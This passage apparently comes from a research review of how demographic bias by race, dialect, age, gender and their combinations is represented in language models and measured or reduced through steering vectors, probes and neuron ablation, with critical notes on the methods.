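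For race, the researchers used names more common among Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The words closest to the Hispanic side included "latino" and "hispanic", which suggests that the direction captured what they intended. Those words also included "drugs" and "illegal", so the direction captured a stereotype about the group as well.

Names also turned out to carry age. Dev and Phillips compared names that were popular in the early 1900s with names from the late 1900s and early 2000s, and found that the two sets lined up with words about old and young people. They then ran WEAT with positive and negative words, before and after removing each direction:

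| Names compared | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 1.80 | 0.43 | 76% |
| White and Hispanic | 1.46 | 0.48 | 67% |
| Young and old | 0.92 | 0.70 | 23% |

The race direction was defined with half of the names and tested on the other half, so the race results don't depend on memorising particular names. The age direction worked much less well. One likely reason is that a name is a loose guide to age, since an Elizabeth could be 8 or 80. But weak results may not be unique to age, because removing the gender direction lowered the score on a different test, about careers and families, by only a quarter.

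The finding about age means that studies using names to signal race may also be measuring age. If a list's White names were mostly popular in the 1940s and its Black names in the 1990s, the "race" direction would also separate old from young. The résumé experiments of Karvonen and Marks varied race and gender but not age, so any age difference between the names they used would look like an effect of race or gender. Matching names by decade of popularity would reduce the problem.

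Race also has more than two groups. Four groups form six pairs, and the groups' averages can differ in up to three independent directions. A direction that separates Black from White names may therefore miss most of what distinguishes Asian names from either.

### One steering vector for each kind of bias

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, avoided the need for matched groups by contrasting answers. They computed eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B, one for each of eight kinds of bias in BBQ:

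1. They took 300 questions about, for example, age. The model read each question twice, once with the letter of a more stereotyped answer and once with the letter of a less stereotyped one.
2. They subtracted one activation from the other at the last token, and took the first principal component of the 300 differences.
3. They added a multiple of this vector at layer 13 or 14 and tuned its strength on separate questions.

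They then tested each vector on 600 new BBQ questions and on CLEAR-Bias, a set of prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers. The BBQ figures are percentages of correct answers, and the CLEAR-Bias figures are percentages of answers that avoid the stereotype:

| Bias | BBQ, no change | BBQ, fairness prompt | BBQ, steering | CLEAR-Bias, no change | CLEAR-Bias, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
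| Age | 40.5 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| Gender | 53.0 | 56.3 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 77.6 |
| Race | 55.5 | 62.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

On BBQ, steering raised accuracy by 26.8 points for age, 14.0 for gender and 9.0 for race. Each category had 600 questions, so the difference between gender and race could be chance, but age's lead is too large to be. Age also had the most room to improve, because its accuracy started at 40.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On CLEAR-Bias, gender gained the most, so these results don't show that age bias is generally the easiest to reduce by steering. Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50.7% to 46.8%.

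The eight vectors separate more stereotyped answers from less stereotyped ones, so it would be a mistake to read them as directions for age, gender and race. The "age" vector, for example, may not distinguish a 25-year-old from a 70-year-old. In the paper's example, steering changes the answer to a question about a traffic offence from "David Li" to "Can't answer". If steering mainly makes the model decline to answer, the eight vectors could be near copies of a single vector for declining, much like the one in FairSteer.

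Siddique and colleagues showed that their vectors also help on other datasets, but they left interactions between kinds of bias to future work, so it is still unknown whether an edit for age helps or harms on race. Two simple checks would settle this. One is to measure the cosines between the eight vectors, and the other is to measure the model's accuracy on questions about race when the age vector is applied.

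### Race conveyed by dialect

A user may also reveal their race through dialect, without giving a name. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested how models handle the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. For comparison, Yang also altered the standard text in other ways, such as swapping letters or translating it.

Among the changes that preserve meaning, rewriting a problem in African American English left the final-layer activations most similar to those for the original. It also reduced accuracy the most, by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for the misspelled and translated versions.

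These results look contradictory, but a high cosine leaves room for a difference that matters. If two activations h and h′ have the same length, then

length of (h − h′) = length of h × √(2 × (1 − cosine))

At a cosine of 0.98, the difference is √0.04 = 0.2 times the length of the activation, which would be a steering dose of 0.2 on Raj's scale. If the difference lies along a direction that later layers use, it can change the answer. A misspelling could move the activation further, but mostly in directions that don't affect those layers.

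Yang's other measurements fit this explanation. A linear probe identified the dialect from the activations with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models, though a classifier that counts words might do as well. Yang also compared the *gradients*, the changes to a model's weights that each text would cause in training. The two versions of a problem had an average cosine of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English, even though they were nearly identical by another internal measure of similarity.

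An auditor should therefore not treat similar activations for a counterfactual pair as evidence of equal treatment. By cosine similarity alone, the dialect rewrite would look like the safest change, although it did the most harm. An auditor learns more by measuring the difference along a direction known to affect the output, and by checking the output itself.

It's less clear that the lost accuracy has anything to do with how a model represents race. The models may just have seen less text in African American English. That would still put its speakers at a disadvantage, but removing a race direction built from names might not help them. Tokenizers also tend to split the dialect's words into more pieces, but Yang ruled this out as the cause by making the models read every text one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

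### Age as a continuum

Age is continuous, so researchers who train a probe to detect age groups have to choose the boundaries. Yida Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), used four groups: under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64. Neplenbroek and colleagues used similar groups, with adults from 20 to 64. Both probes would put a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old job applicant in the same group, so neither could distinguish younger from older working-age adults, the age difference that matters most in hiring.

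Comparing only old and young people can miss a bias for or against the ages in between. Martra and colleagues, for example, scored neurons on pairs such as "old neighbor" and "young neighbor". Suppose a model rates otherwise identical applicants aged 22, 35 and 60 at 5, 8 and 5 out of 10 (invented numbers). Comparing the youngest with the oldest would show no bias, and a straight line fitted to all three ratings would be almost flat, falling by 0.016 points per year. The preference for the 35-year-old is visible only when each age's rating is examined separately. A better experiment would give the model the same résumé with the age set to 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65, and record both the projection and the decision each time.

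Age is also relevant to more tasks than race or gender, particularly in medicine, so an edit that makes a model ignore age would remove some differences that should be there. The same can happen with gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that when OLMo-7B described patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of them were women. The disease is only somewhat more common in women, so the model exaggerates a real difference. An edit should therefore aim for the actual share of patients who are women rather than an even split. For age, researchers would need a reference value for each age and each medical question, which is much more work than checking that two numbers are equal.

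### Strong age associations in outputs

Tests of outputs have found strong age associations, though not on every measure. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) gave GPT-4 BBQ questions and Bai and colleagues' word test in five languages. Age showed the most bias on the word test, with a score above 0.75 out of 1 in every language. It showed the least bias of the five categories on BBQ, where the scores on ambiguous questions in Arabic and Chinese leaned slightly against the stereotype.

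The contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks. The age score comes from one word list, whereas the race score averages several, some of which showed almost no bias. Liang and Mahmoud also used only the first 100 BBQ questions in each category. BBQ has about 180 questions per template on average, so if its files group questions by template, those 100 may cover only one or two stereotypes about age.

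Stories are a less artificial test. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts covered 22 everyday topics and asked for a story about "a person", "a younger adult" or "an older adult". When the prompt gave no age, the main character had a median age of 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Only 15 of these characters were 60 or older, all from Gemini.

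In stories about older adults, a younger person helped the main character about 55% of the time, and someone of the same age only 8% of the time. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference was not significant. Some of the stereotyping was friendly in tone, as in the line that gave the paper its title.

These results concern associations. There is less evidence that age changes models' decisions, and the automatic search by Arcuschin and colleagues found none that met its criteria.

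### Internal studies of age

Few studies have looked for age bias inside models, and most of those treat age as one category among many. The probes of Yida Chen and colleagues are weak evidence, since Garg matched their accuracy without a language model. Neplenbroek and colleagues have better evidence, because their users stated an age in a controlled sentence and then talked about neutral topics. After six rounds of conversation, the probe on Llama was still over 90% accurate, while the one on OLMo had dropped to 67%. A model may therefore represent a stated age less clearly as a conversation goes on.

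They also tried steering the models with the probes' weights. When a user had stated one group but mentioned stereotypes about another, steering toward the stated group made the models' answers mention it more often. When the user had not stated a group, steering toward "no information" failed to stop the models from guessing, and their answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

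*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. It covers seven kinds of bias, including age and gender, but uses nationality instead of race. The models filled in the blank in sentences like "___ are always too sensitive about things". Gamboa and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raised the probability of the stereotyped group over the alternative. They kept the top 500 neurons for each kind of bias and counted how many each pair of biases shared.

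On average, age bias shared 25.5% of its neurons with another kind of bias in Llama 3.1 8B, 42.4% in Olmo 3 7B and 47.6% in Gemma 3 4B. By chance, the overlap in Llama would be about 0.1%, because the model has roughly 459,000 such neurons. Gender had the lowest average overlap in Gemma and religion had the highest in Olmo, so the figures don't fully support Gamboa and colleagues' suggestion that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent all bias.

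The overlap may also come from the task, because every prompt had the same fill-in-the-blank format. Most of the neurons found in Llama were in the last two layers, close to the output, and some of them may help fill the blank whatever the sentence is about. Repeating the search with sentences about cats and dogs would show how much of the overlap is specific to sentences about people.

Setting bias neurons to zero cut the BBQ bias score by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge tests dropped from 53.5% to 43.2%. A damaged model that picked people at random would have a bias score near zero, so Olmo's smaller reduction is more convincing, because its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The main results average over all seven kinds of bias, so they don't show how much age bias fell.

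### Combinations of gender, race and age

A model could treat older people and women fairly on average and still treat older women badly. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), a study of image generators, distinguishes two accounts of how identities combine. In the *additive* account, the disadvantages of each identity add up, while in the *interactive* account, the combination has effects beyond that sum.

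For activations, there is a direct way to test this. Take the average activation m of each of four groups and calculate

interaction = m(older women) − m(older men) − m(younger women) + m(younger men)

The interaction between gender and age is the gender difference among older people minus the gender difference among younger people. If gender and age combine additively, it is zero apart from noise. Suppose the average activations are (1, 1, 0) for younger men, (4, 1, 0) for younger women, (1, 3, 0) for older men and (4, 3, 2) for older women. The interaction is then (0, 0, 2). A gender direction based on younger people would be (1, 0, 0), and an age direction based on men would be (0, 1, 0). Removing both would leave the third number unchanged, and later layers could still use it to distinguish older women from the other groups.

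No published study appears to have run this test on gender, race and age directions in a language model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's balanced dialogues would suit this test well for gender and race. The word-embedding study *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) builds compound vectors for gender and race from separate lists of terms, so it can't show how a language model represents a Black woman. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) covers eight combinations of race and gender, but it measures the words a medical model predicts, not its internal directions.

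Karvonen and Marks subtract a race correction and a gender correction together. Even if the two directions combine additively, this is exact only if they are at right angles. If their cosine is 0.3 and the gender correction moves the activation by 2.5, it also shifts the race projection 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 away from its target. Removing the whole plane that contains both directions would avoid this.

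The best test of additivity so far examines models' outputs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real answers. Among the real respondents, the combined effect of two identities on opinions, such as being Black and Republican, was close to the sum of their separate effects.

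To see whether the models combined identities too, they looked at the models' errors. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model's predicted shares for Black respondents are off by (0.10, −0.10, 0). For Republicans, they are off by (0, 0.10, −0.10). A model that used both identities should make both errors at once for Black Republicans, which gives (0.10, 0, −0.10). If the actual error is (0.09, −0.08, −0.01), its cosine is 0.99 with the first error but only 0.59 with the sum, so the model seems to have ignored the party. (These numbers are invented.)

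With GPT-4o-mini, a single identity explained the error better than the sum of the two in 78.4% of cases. Choosing the better of two single identities favors the single-identity explanation, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos also calculated that a model that added identities perfectly would score 40.3% and one that always dropped an identity would score 84.3%. GPT-4o-mini is therefore (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87 of the way from adding identities perfectly to always dropping one. Asking a model to consider both identities did not help.

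The models tended to drop race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real people's opinions. They may still use race when they judge a job applicant, since that is a different task from predicting a group's opinions. But the result does mean that an auditor can't estimate how a model treats older Black women by adding up separate results for age, race and gender. The combination needs its own test, with enough examples of that group to detect a difference.
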